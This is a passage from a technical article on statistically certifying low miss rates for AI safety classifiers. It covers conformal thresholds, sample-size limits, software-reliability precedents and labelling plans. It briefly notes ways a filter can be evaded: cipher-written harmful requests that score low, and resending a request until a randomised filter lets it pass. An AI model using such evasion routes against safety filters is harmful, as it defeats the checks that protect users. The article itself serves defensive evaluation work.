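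Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, reach the same rule through Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits the more serious kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. Their "umbrella algorithm" splits the examples of the serious class in half. It trains any scoring method, such as logistic regression or a random forest, on one half together with the examples of the other class, then sorts the scores of the held-out half to find the threshold. The serious class has the low scores in their notation, so the algorithm counts from the top of the list, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

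The rule is closely related to the Clopper–Pearson test. A threshold at the j-th smallest score misses j − 1 calibration examples, and the binomial condition holds exactly when the upper limit for j − 1 misses in n is α or lower. The sample sizes for the fixed-threshold test therefore also apply to setting a threshold. At 95% confidence and a target of 0.0001, a team with 29,956 examples can set the threshold at the lowest score, a team with about 47,400 at the second-lowest, and a team with about 63,000 at the third-lowest. Using the same examples to set the threshold does not raise the risk, because n, α and δ determine the rank j before anyone sees the scores. A team that picked the rank or target after seeing the scores would lose this protection.

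With 99 harmful examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the average rule sets the threshold at the 5th smallest score, since 0.05 × 100 is 5. The true miss rate at that threshold has a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. The high-confidence version with δ = 5% sets the threshold at the 2nd smallest score, which allows one miss among the 99 examples. If the true miss rate were 5%, the probability of at most one miss would be 3.9%, which is below δ, and the probability of at most two would be 12.2%, which is above it.

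With 200,000 examples and a target of 0.0001, the average rule uses the 20th smallest score and the high-confidence rule uses the 13th.

| | 99 examples, target 5% | 200,000 examples, target 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rule | 5th smallest score | 20th smallest score |
| Chance that its true miss rate exceeds the target | 44% | 47% |
| High-confidence rule (δ = 5%) | 2nd smallest score | 13th smallest score |
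| Chance that its true miss rate exceeds the target | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Its average miss rate | 2% | 0.000065 |

Higher confidence requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. This effect shrinks as the number of examples grows. The high-confidence threshold's average miss rate is 40% of the other threshold's in the smaller example and 65% in the larger one. With two million examples and a target of 0.0001, the ranks would be about 177 for the high-confidence threshold and 200 for the other.

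### The minimum number of examples

The lowest score (j = 1) is the most cautious threshold the rule can choose. The condition then becomes (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which is the formula for a fixed threshold with no misses. For a target miss rate of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, the minimum is again 29,956 examples.

The two minimums agree because a fixed threshold passes the zero-miss test exactly when it is no higher than the lowest calibration score. A team that has already fixed a threshold can therefore lower it to the lowest score if the classifier misses any calibration example, without raising its risk. Whether or not the team lowers it, the final threshold is at or below the lowest score, and the lowest score is too high with probability at most δ.

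Tong and colleagues give a minimum of 59 examples for a 5% target at 95% confidence. They also give 45 for a 10% target at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% target at 90%, but their formula gives 29 and 45 respectively. They say a team with too few examples must accept a higher target or a higher risk of exceeding it. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of such a shortage. A widely used lung cancer dataset has 181 patients, of whom 31 have the rarer type, mesothelioma. Setting a threshold that misses at most 5% of mesothelioma cases, with 95% confidence, would take 59 mesothelioma patients.

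The high-confidence rule needs about three times as many examples as the average rule's 9,999, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. With 9,999 examples, the average guarantee at 0.0001 is equivalent to a high-confidence guarantee with a 37% risk of a false certificate. No distribution-free method can provide these guarantees with many fewer examples.

### What happens when teams tune to the observed miss rate

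Tong and colleagues simulated the common practice of choosing a threshold from the observed error rate. They drew 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 examples split about evenly between two classes. Each class's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages were 2 apart. On each dataset, they chose the most permissive threshold that kept the observed rate of the serious error at or below 5%. They then used the bell curves to calculate each threshold's true rate of that error, which was below 5% for only about half of the thresholds.

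They also tried five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error rates of five groups of examples. The result was the same because nothing in this simulation needed training, so the average over five equal groups is the error rate on the whole sample. The umbrella algorithm kept the true error rate below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets.

The binomial formula predicts these results. With 500 examples of the serious class, the observed-rate method allows 25 errors, and the true rate then exceeds 5% about 55% of the time. To keep that risk below 5%, the method would have to allow at most 16 errors.

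The observed-rate method is even less reliable for rare misses. With 10,000 harmful examples and a target of 0.0001, it allows one miss, and the resulting classifier's true miss rate exceeds the target about 74% of the time.

The correct method may be unable to certify a low miss rate when the serious class is small. Tong and colleagues applied it to data from the Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass killings by governments. Of 6,365 observations, only 60 preceded a mass killing. Splitting these in half leaves 30 to set the threshold, too few to certify a miss rate below 7.4% at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues suggest a 20% limit on missed mass killings for political scientists who want a false-alarm rate of no more than 40%.

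### One driver or a whole fleet

Whether a team can accept the average guarantee depends on how many harmful inputs will be judged against the same threshold. For this reason, Luo and colleagues find the guarantee more reassuring for a single driver than for a company with a large fleet. They attribute the company's risk of correlated failures to the data, not the method, because situations close together in time are alike.

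However, failures would be correlated under the average guarantee even if every situation were independent, because the same threshold applies to all of them. A miss is evidence that the team drew an unlucky calibration set and that its threshold is too high. After one miss, the probability that the classifier misses the next harmful input rises from j/(n + 1) to (j + 1)/(n + 2). With 9,999 examples and the threshold at the lowest score, that probability roughly doubles, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,001. With 199,999 examples and the threshold at the 20th smallest score, it rises by only 5%.

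The average guarantee fully applies to a driver who faces one dangerous situation, because the chance of a miss, averaged over calibration sets, is 1 in 10,000. A service that receives a million harmful requests would miss 100 of them on average over calibration sets, but it has only one calibration set. There is a 37% chance that its threshold will miss more than 100 per million in the long run, and a 5% chance that it will miss more than about 300.

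Luo and colleagues defend the average guarantee partly because robots and cars produce correlated data, and they say standard statistical guarantees don't apply to such data. In their own driving example, though, the calibration snippets are independent of one another. The high-confidence rule can therefore limit the miss rate for each new snippet, provided that the new snippets come from the same distribution and are independent of the calibration set. Misses may still cluster within a trip, but this doesn't change the rate. The main obstacle to using the high-confidence rule is that it needs 59 dangerous situations to meet a 5% target, while the average rule can meet it with 19.

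*Conformal Risk Control* compares the two kinds of guarantee and adds that high-confidence guarantees are harder for non-statisticians to interpret, since users have to choose δ as well as α. Leaving out δ makes the claim simpler, but the risk of an unlucky calibration set remains. An operator that applies one threshold to many harmful inputs should use the high-confidence rule. The average rule suits people who rely on a system once. It can also suit an operator that regularly sets a new threshold from fresh examples, because good and bad thresholds then balance over time. At a target of 0.0001, each new threshold would need at least 9,999 new harmful examples.

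### When many examples have the same score

The Beta distribution assumes that no two scores are equal, but large language models often give different inputs the same score when a developer asks them to rate inputs. *ConformalGuard* tested three classifiers on about 40,000 emails. BERT, a small language model trained on the task, produced 1,176 different scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which received only instructions, produced 11 and 10 different scores.

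*ConformalGuard* sets its threshold from legitimate emails to limit false alarms, so it guarantees nothing about misses, but equal scores cause the same problem for both kinds of guarantee. With a false-alarm target of 1%, thresholds tuned on a separate validation set gave false-alarm rates of 4.0% for Claude and 1.5% for GPT-4o. The conformal rule, using 2,000 legitimate emails, reduced these to 0.8% and 0.1%. But the share of unwanted emails that GPT-4o caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because its next available threshold would have exceeded the target and the rule had to use one much stricter than the target required. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of rescaling scores, did not help because neither can separate emails with the same score.

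The equivalent problem for a miss-rate certificate is a threshold so low that it flags too much. Suppose a language model gives 3 of 30,000 harmful examples a score of 0, the lowest possible. A high-confidence rule with a target of 0.0001 must then set the threshold at 0, so the classifier flags every input, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the classifier useless. Using the next available score as the threshold would miss all three examples, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 0.00026.

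*ConformalGuard* reports two remedies. One is to run the model several times with some randomness and average the results. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o increased the number of different scores from 33 for a single random run to 105. The share of unwanted emails it caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%. A team that uses this method has to build the averaging into the classifier before calibrating it.

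The other remedy is to break ties at random, so that the system flags only some of the inputs at a given score. This raised GPT-4o's catch rate to 80.0% with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, which the paper attributes to chance variation in the test set. However, 17.2% of decisions depended on the random draw, and two runs with different random numbers disagreed on 7.0% of emails. Random decisions would also weaken a filter that blocks dangerous requests, because a user could resend the same request until it passed.

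### Small calibration sets

*ConformalGuard* also measured how results vary with the number of calibration examples. It drew samples of different sizes from its 2,000 legitimate emails and set BERT's threshold for a false-alarm target of 1%.

| Legitimate calibration emails | False-alarm rate, mean ± standard deviation | Share of unwanted emails caught, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 |
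| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |
| 2,000 (all) | 0.6% ± 0.0 | 99.5% ± 0.0 |

The mean miss rate stays within the target at every size, but with 100 emails the standard deviation is as large as the mean, so a single threshold can have a miss rate above the target. The standard deviation in the last row is zero only because every draw of 2,000 emails from a set of 2,000 contains the same emails. For fresh sets of 2,000, the Beta distribution gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

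*ConformalGuard* recommends at least 1,000 legitimate examples. At a 1% target, the conformal rule then uses the 10th most extreme score. At a target of 0.0001, a team would need 99,999 harmful examples to use the 10th smallest harmful score. Whether a calibration set is large enough depends on its size multiplied by the target, so 10,000 examples is a large set for a target of 10% but about the minimum for 0.0001.

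*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (December 2025) addresses this problem for engineering models that predict quantities such as the pressure on an aircraft's surface. For a nominal error rate of 10%, the Beta distribution implies that one model in twenty has a true error rate above about 15% with 100 calibration examples, and above about 11.6% with 1,000. The paper proposes a guarantee for an individual model's error rate that approaches the standard conformal guarantee as the calibration set grows. The paper includes open-source software for applying it.

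The paper adds that a large dataset can become small when a team needs a separate guarantee for each part of it. An aircraft designer may want one for each region of the surface, and some regions have very few measurements. A safety team would have the same problem if it wanted a separate miss-rate limit for each type of harm. With 30,000 harmful examples, it could certify a miss rate of 0.0001 at 95% confidence for the whole mixture. If the examples were divided equally among ten types of harm, each type would have 3,000, and the team could certify a miss rate no lower than about 0.001 for each type at the same confidence.

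## Why no assumption-free method escapes the limit

With 1,000 harmful examples, no method can reliably certify a miss rate of 0.0001 without assuming something about the harmful inputs the team has not seen. The conformal rule uses only the order of the harmful scores, but the limit also applies to methods that use the values of the scores, the text of the inputs or millions of harmless examples. The proof compares two possible worlds that usually produce the same data.

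### Two worlds that look alike

In world A, the classifier scores every harmful input above 0.9 and nearly all harmless inputs between 0.1 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 or lower would flag almost everything, so a useful threshold must be above 0.1.

World B is the same except that a small fraction q of harmful inputs, called hidden inputs, score below 0.1. They might be requests written in a cipher that never appeared in the training data. Every useful threshold misses all of them, so its miss rate in world B is at least q.

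Suppose that q is slightly larger than the target α, and that a team in world B collects n independent harmful examples.

1. The probability that none of the n examples is hidden is (1 − q)^n.
2. If none is hidden, the examples follow the same distribution as in world A. A method that returns a useful threshold with probability β in world A therefore does so with probability β here too.
3. Any useful threshold in world B has a miss rate above α, so certifying it is an error.
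4. The risk of a false certificate is therefore at least (1 − q)^n × β, and a high-confidence guarantee requires this to be no more than δ.

The argument works for any q above α, however close, so

β ≤ δ / (1 − α)^n

For 1,000 examples, a target of 0.0001 and a δ of 5%, the right side is 0.05/0.905, or about 5.5%. So a method whose guarantee holds in every world gives the team in world A a useful threshold at most about 5.5% of the time, even though the classifier there makes no mistakes.

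The limit rises to 13.6% with 10,000 examples and 36.9% with 20,000. It reaches 100% at 29,956, the minimum number of examples for the high-confidence conformal rule. With that many examples, the rule sets the threshold at the lowest harmful score, which is always above 0.9 in world A. No other distribution-free method can guarantee a useful threshold in world A with fewer examples.

The argument applies to any method, including one that reads the inputs, inspects the classifier's internal workings or studies any number of harmless examples, because all of these can be identical in the two worlds. Unlabelled traffic doesn't help either if the hidden inputs resemble harmless ones, since the traffic as a whole can then look the same in both worlds. A method can therefore rule out world B only by making an assumption.

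### The average guarantee

The average guarantee allows some bad thresholds as long as the average miss rate is at most α. In world B, a new harmful input is hidden with probability q, and any useful threshold misses hidden inputs. The average miss rate is therefore at least q(1 − q)^n × β, so the guarantee can hold only if this bound is at most α.

The team's method has to work for every q, including the one that makes q(1 − q)^n largest. That value is q = 1/(n + 1), where the expression is about 1/(e(n + 1)) and e is 2.718. Therefore

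β ≤ e × α × (n + 1), approximately

For 1,000 examples and a target of 0.0001, this is about 27%. The most troublesome hidden inputs make up about one in a thousand harmful inputs, ten times the target. Rarer ones would cause too few misses to push the average miss rate above the target, and more common ones would usually turn up in the calibration set.

The limit is tighter if the guarantee has to hold for data that are only exchangeable. Suppose that exactly one of the n + 1 harmful inputs, including the new one, is hidden, and that each is equally likely to be the hidden one. The new input is hidden with probability 1/(n + 1). In that case the calibration set looks exactly like one from world A, so with probability β the method returns a useful threshold and misses the new input. The overall miss rate is therefore at least β/(n + 1), and the guarantee requires β ≤ α(n + 1). This bound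 on β is 10% for 1,000 examples and reaches 100% at 9,999, the minimum for the average conformal rule.

The table gives the highest possible chance of a useful threshold in world A for a target of 0.0001.

| Harmful examples n | High-confidence guarantee, δ = 5% | Average guarantee, independent examples | Average guarantee, exchangeable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 27% | 10% |
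| 3,000 | 6.7% | 82% | 30% |
| 9,999 | 13.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 29,956 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the examples are independent, the average guarantee needs somewhat fewer of them. A team could fix a threshold in advance, use it only if it catches all n examples, and otherwise flag every input. If the threshold's true miss rate is p, the average miss rate of this procedure is p(1 − p)^n, which is never more than about 1/(e(n + 1)). A target of 0.0001 then needs about 3,680 examples instead of 9,999. The reduction comes from averaging over the two outcomes. A threshold with a true miss rate of 0.00027 would be used 37% of the time, and the other 63% of the time the classifier would flag everything and miss nothing.

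The factor e also appears in a classical learning theory result quoted by Devroye and Lugosi (1995). When a perfect rule exists, a rule learned from n examples has, in the worst case, an average error of at least (V − 1)/(2en) × (1 − 1/n), where V measures how flexible the family of possible rules is. Devroye and Lugosi note that their own results also hold for methods that make random choices.

### Meeting the target by flagging at random

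A randomized method can reach these limits, but it is useless in practice. With 1,000 examples, it could set the threshold at the lowest score 5.5% of the time and flag everything the other 94.5%. The lowest score is too high with probability at most 90.5%, so the risk of a false certificate is at most 5.5% × 90.5%, or 5%, and the guarantee is valid.

A method with no data could do almost as well by returning an arbitrary threshold 5% of the time, since the 1,000 harmful examples raise the chance of a useful threshold only from 5% to 5.5%. *Are all models wrong?* (2025) describes the same trick for a different problem, showing from data that every model in some class has at least a certain error. A method allowed to be wrong 5% of the time can ignore the data and claim a positive error at random 5% of the time. The paper therefore calls a method trivial if it makes such a claim at most slightly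 more than 5% of the time. By that standard, every distribution-free method for certifying a miss rate of 0.0001 with high confidence from 1,000 examples is trivial.

A system could meet the average guarantee by flagging some inputs at random. Flagging 99.99% of inputs this way gives a miss rate of exactly 0.0001 without any calibration. With 1,000 harmful examples, the system could flag 89.99% of inputs at random and flag the rest only if they score at least as high as the lowest-scoring harmful example. Its average miss rate would again be 0.0001 (0.1001 × 1/1,001), but it would flag about nine out of ten harmless inputs.

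### The false-alarm limit for warning systems

Luo and colleagues prove a limit of this kind directly for false alarms. Their Proposition 2 covers a warning system that has n unsafe calibration examples and guarantees an average miss rate of at most α. Its false-alarm rate is at least

1 − (1 + n)α

For 1,000 examples and a target of 0.0001, that is about 90%.

The proof considers systems that make a random choice for each input. With probability γ, the system decides from the rank of the new score among the n unsafe scores. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

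- If the rank-based part raises the alarm at every rank, the false-alarm rate is 100% and the limit holds.
- If it lets at least one rank pass, an unsafe input lands on that rank with probability 1/(n + 1), because all ranks are equally likely. The miss rate is then at least γ/(n + 1), so the target requires γ ≤ (n + 1)α. Since the system raises the alarm regardless of rank with probability 1 − γ, the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − γ, and therefore at least 1 − (n + 1)α.

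In an earlier version of their paper, Luo and colleagues argued that any distribution-free rule should depend only on the ordering of the scores. In the later version, they prove the limit only for rank-based rules and conjecture that it holds for all others.

The conjecture is true for guarantees that must hold for all exchangeable data, the condition Luo and colleagues use. The argument with one hidden unsafe input proves this if that input looks like a randomly chosen safe one. The new input is the hidden one with probability 1/(n + 1). In that case the system receives the same data as it would for a safe input, so it raises no alarm with probability 1 minus its false-alarm rate. The probability of a miss in this way must not exceed α, which gives the same formula. The conjecture is false if the guarantee has to hold only for independent examples. With 1,000 examples, a system that uses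 a threshold fixed in advance, as described above, and flags other inputs at random could then have a false-alarm rate of about 73%.

For the 5% target in Luo and colleagues' driving example, the minimum false-alarm rate is 95% with no unsafe examples, 70% with five, 45% with ten and zero with nineteen or more.

### False alarms in the driving and grasping experiments

Luo and colleagues tested their method on recordings of real traffic. They used Trajectron++, a program that predicts the movements of nearby road users, and scored each situation by the predicted distance to the other road user, treating those in the car's direction of travel as closer. They counted a situation as unsafe if the true distance later fell below a set limit.

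The nuScenes dataset contains 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. Because movements within a scene are related, the team took one random trajectory from each scene. They ran every experiment on 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results.

The nuScenes calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe examples and the Lyft sets about 50. The average miss rates stayed within the guaranteed limit and differed from the target by at most one or two percentage points. The false-alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. The lowest targets in these experiments were a few per cent, for which 50 examples are enough. At a target of 0.0001, the false-alarm rate with 70 unsafe examples would be at least 99.3%.

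The team then varied n, the number of unsafe nuScenes examples. When n was small, the sum of the target miss rate and the false-alarm rate was high, as Proposition 2 predicts. When they kept the target proportional to 1/n, so that it loosened as n fell, the false-alarm rate stayed low and fairly flat. A warning system with few unsafe examples will therefore have a loose target, a high false-alarm rate, or both.

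In the second experiment, a robot had to pick up objects, and an unsafe case was a grasp that would fail. The score came from a neural network that predicts whether a grasp will succeed. The dataset had about 500,000 simulated attempts not used to train the network, and each calibration set contained half of them. The miss rates were on target.

| Target miss rate | Observed miss rate | False-alarm rate |
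|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

Calibration examples were plentiful here, so the 11% false-alarm rate comes from overlap between the scores of good and bad grasps.

To show the effect of a worse score, the team mixed random noise into the network's predictions. The miss rate stayed within the limit each time, but false alarms rose as the share of noise went from a quarter to a half. With pure noise, the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%, the same as flagging that share of inputs at random.

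Luo and colleagues also argue that users need not worry much about many failures occurring together, because the miss rate varied little between splits. They cite variances below 0.003 on the Lyft data. But variance is in squared units, so the standard deviation is easier to compare with the target. At a 6% target, the standard deviation was 3.7 percentage points (variance 0.0014). At a 2% target, it was 3.1 points (variance 0.00096), which is larger than the target. Some of this spread comes from chance in the test sets, but it is too wide to reassure an operator who will use a single threshold.

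### High confidence does not require 1/α² examples

Luo and colleagues say that their method needs a number of unsafe examples proportional to 1/α, while standard analysis for a high-confidence guarantee needs a number proportional to 1/α². They derive the second figure from Hoeffding's inequality, which they describe as the tightest possible bound up to constants, but the exact binomial test is tighter when misses are rare. At their 5% target, the average guarantee needs 19 examples. A guarantee with 95% confidence needs 59 with the exact test and 600 with Hoeffding's inequality.

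Certifying the target with 95% confidence therefore takes about three times as many harmful examples as the average guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality makes the factor look like about 30 at this target and 15,000 at a target of 0.0001. This overestimate makes high confidence seem out of reach at low targets and the average guarantee seem like the only practical choice.

Learning theorists had established the 1/α rate much earlier. In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues prove that distribution-free learning needs a number of examples of order (1/α) ln(1/δ) + V/α, where V is again the flexibility of the family of rules and α is the permitted error. They compare this with a known upper limit for methods that fit their training examples perfectly. That limit is larger only by a logarithmic factor in the second term, and neither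 formula contains 1/α².

### The same limit in software reliability

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers took over control of aircraft and nuclear plants. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish failure rates below about one in ten million per hour, a range they called "ultrareliability". They considered requirements of 10^−7 to 10^−9 for the probability of failure during missions of one to ten hours.

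A system allowed at most a 10^−9 probability of failure on a ten-hour flight needs a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies together would take 114 years. Distinguishing this system from one ten times worse would take about three failures, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid the limit by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In data from an earlier NASA experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after engineers removed one bug to 0.08% after they removed six. A curve fitted to these figures implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

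The other way was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But an experiment that ran 27 versions on a million inputs found far more joint failures than independence predicts. At very low failure rates, testing cannot show whether versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would estimate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

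Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with data. They showed that an observer who starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a program run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of running without failure for the same period again. To give it an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would need to have seen a billion already, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini attributed this limit to a shortage of evidence that better statistical models could not overcome.

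If we start out ignorant of the success rate, the chance of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of a failure is 1/(n + 2). This is almost the same as the 1/(n + 1) that the average guarantee gives for a threshold at the lowest of n scores, although the reasoning is different.

Littlewood and Strigini cite data that make world B look less contrived. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so no realistic test would have found any particular one of them. They also mention guidelines for the British nuclear industry that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The industry instead relies on separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

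### Replies to the 1993 papers

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the statistics altogether, arguing that runs of a program are not repeated trials with a constant chance of failure. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing and then failed on 29 February 2020. Another example is a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next use. They also reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems. For failure probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.001 per demand, the standard requires 30,000 demands without failure at 95% confidence, which is the rule of three applied to the lower end of the range.

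A classifier that scores each input with no memory of earlier ones avoids the counter problem, but the calendar example still applies fully because harmful requests can change after the test. In either case the objection makes the limit more severe, because 30,000 successes are weaker evidence than the binomial formula implies if the trials are not alike.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include doubts about independence in the calculation and derive conservative bounds on the probability of failure after a test with no failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend this work by looking for the worst result across a collection of Bayesian analyses. Such methods still require the assessor to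 state some prior beliefs, so they are not distribution-free.

Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote the other 1993 paper, describe two opposite reactions to the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Some practitioners thought that demanding failure probabilities for design faults wasted resources and encouraged self-deception. Others used the 1993 argument to defend the existing aviation standard, which certified software by the quality of its development because nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views, arguing that deciding which development practices make a system safe enough is itself a question about probabilities, and that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful.

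They also correct readers who attribute a fixed limit to them, often a failure probability of 10^−4 or 10^−5 per demand. They had argued that the amount of failure-free operation needed depends on the claim and the level of confidence, and that the feasible amount differs between systems. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of 10^−7 per demand, while a reactor proposed for Britain twenty years later needed 10^−9.

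By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini say the main doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the method of judging each result can be trusted. Butler and Finelli had already allowed one exception to their argument, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If the system in their flight example received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from more than a million years to 1.32 years.

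A safety classifier is close to this exception because its target is a rate per harmful input, not per hour, and a computer can score 30,000 inputs quickly. But independent, correctly labelled harmful examples are scarce.

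## Planning how many examples to collect

Harmful examples are scarce, so teams have a strong incentive to collect only the minimum. For a target miss rate of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, the minimum is 29,956 examples with no misses allowed. Collecting only that many is usually a poor plan, because a classifier whose true miss rate is well below the target can still fail the test.

### How often a good classifier passes

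The pass probability is the chance that a classifier that meets the target passes the planned test. For a test that allows no misses, it is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true miss rate and n is the number of examples. With 29,956 examples, a classifier whose true miss rate is half the target (0.00005) passes only 22% of the time. A classifier with a tenth of the target miss rate (0.00001) passes 74% of the time, which leaves a 26% chance that it fails after the team has paid for all the examples.

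Allowing a few misses raises the probability of passing but requires more examples. Every plan in the table has the same 5% risk of a false certificate for a target miss rate of 0.0001.

| Misses allowed | Harmful examples n | Pass probability, true miss rate 0.00005 | Pass probability, true miss rate 0.00002 | Pass probability, true miss rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
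| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 57% | 98% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 194,400 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the classifier's true miss rate is a tenth of the target, the plan that allows one miss is worth the extra examples. It takes 58% more examples than the minimum and cuts the chance of failure from 26% to 8%. If the true miss rate is half the target, the team has to allow 12 misses and collect about 194,400 examples for an 80% chance of passing.

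### Choosing n and the allowed misses together

A team can work out its own plan in six steps.

1. Set the target α, the accepted risk δ and the lowest acceptable pass probability, for example 80%.
2. Guess the classifier's true miss rate, p, from harmful examples that will not be in the test.
3. Start with k = 0 allowed misses. Find the smallest n for which a classifier with a miss rate of exactly α would have k or fewer misses with probability at most δ.
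4. For that n and k, calculate the probability that a classifier with miss rate p has k or fewer misses. This is the pass probability.
5. If it is too low, add one to k and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Write down n and k before scoring any test example.

A spreadsheet can do both calculations. CHISQ.INV(1 − δ, 2k + 2) / (2α) gives n almost exactly when α is small, and BINOM.DIST(k, n, p, TRUE) gives the pass probability. With k = 1, α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, n is 9.488 / 0.0002, or about 47,400. If p = 0.00001, the pass probability is then 92%.

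The number of examples needed depends mainly on how far the classifier's true miss rate, p, is below the target. For an 80% chance of passing, a classifier needs about 63,000 examples if p is a fifth of the target, about 91,500 if p is a third, and nearly 900,000 if p is three-quarters.

The guess in step 2 will be rough, because measuring a miss rate of 0.00001 well takes more examples than the test itself. A bad guess does not invalidate the certificate, since step 3 does not use p. It only makes the actual pass probability differ from the planned one. A team that cannot collect enough examples can lower the threshold before the test, which reduces p and raises the pass probability but causes more false alarms.

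A team that uses the high-confidence rule to set its threshold from the harmful scores needs only the minimum number of examples, because it has no further test to pass. Extra examples let it set a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found a similar effect in legal document review. Software ranks the documents, and reviewers read down the ranking until they have found a promised share of the relevant ones. A random sample of relevant documents is used to certify the stopping point. When the sample is small, a valid stopping rule has to be so conservative that reviewers keep reading long after they have found that share. A larger sample lowered the total cost in almost all the cases they examined.

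### The labelling work behind each harmful example

These are counts of harmful examples, but reviewers have to look through far more inputs to find them. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers need to check about 300 million randomly sampled inputs to find 30,000 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, that takes 2.5 million hours. If one input in 100 is harmful, they need to check about 3 million. The plan with 12 allowed misses would require almost 2 billion reviews at the lower prevalence.

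Reviewing only the inputs that the classifier flagged takes much less work, and many companies already do it to check for false alarms. It finds no misses, because a miss is a harmful input that the classifier did not flag. A team that tested its classifier on harmful examples collected this way would always measure a miss rate of zero.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) examines this problem for social media companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei and colleagues argue for reporting precision, the share of removed posts that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removes. Recall is one minus the miss rate. A random sample of removed posts is enough to estimate precision,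 but estimating recall requires searching the posts that the system left up.

Wei and colleagues also built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter removed about a third of the roughly 100,000 toxic comments, yet its overall accuracy was nearly 95%. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of the comments that remained, and they call this share the false-negative rate. The miss rate, which is the share of toxic comments that the filter failed to remove, was about 67%. Readers of a company's published rate therefore have to check which total the company divided by.

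### Sampling below the threshold

To reduce the labelling, Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling. A second classifier scores the unflagged comments, and the team sorts them by score into groups of equal size. Reviewers label a small pilot sample from each group. The team then uses the pilot results to assign most of the remaining labelling to the groups where the share of toxic comments is most uncertain, and combines the group estimates in proportion to group size. A poor second classifier doesn't bias the result, because people supply the labels. To estimate the 4.1% figure to within a fifth of its value in the simulation, the best version of the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst choices saved no labels.

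Importance sampling goes further by choosing individual inputs with unequal probabilities. It favours inputs that look like errors and gives each error it finds a smaller weight to compensate. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluation when one class is extremely rare, says that stratified sampling is considered less effective than importance sampling at reducing variance. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods and measures efficiency by comparing the estimate's average squared error with that of a random sample of the same size.

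With 100 labels, their combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling on a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 0.99% of the time. On a smaller set of digits, however, it was only 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient. The lowest error rate in their experiments was 0.44%, which is 44 times a target of 0.01%.

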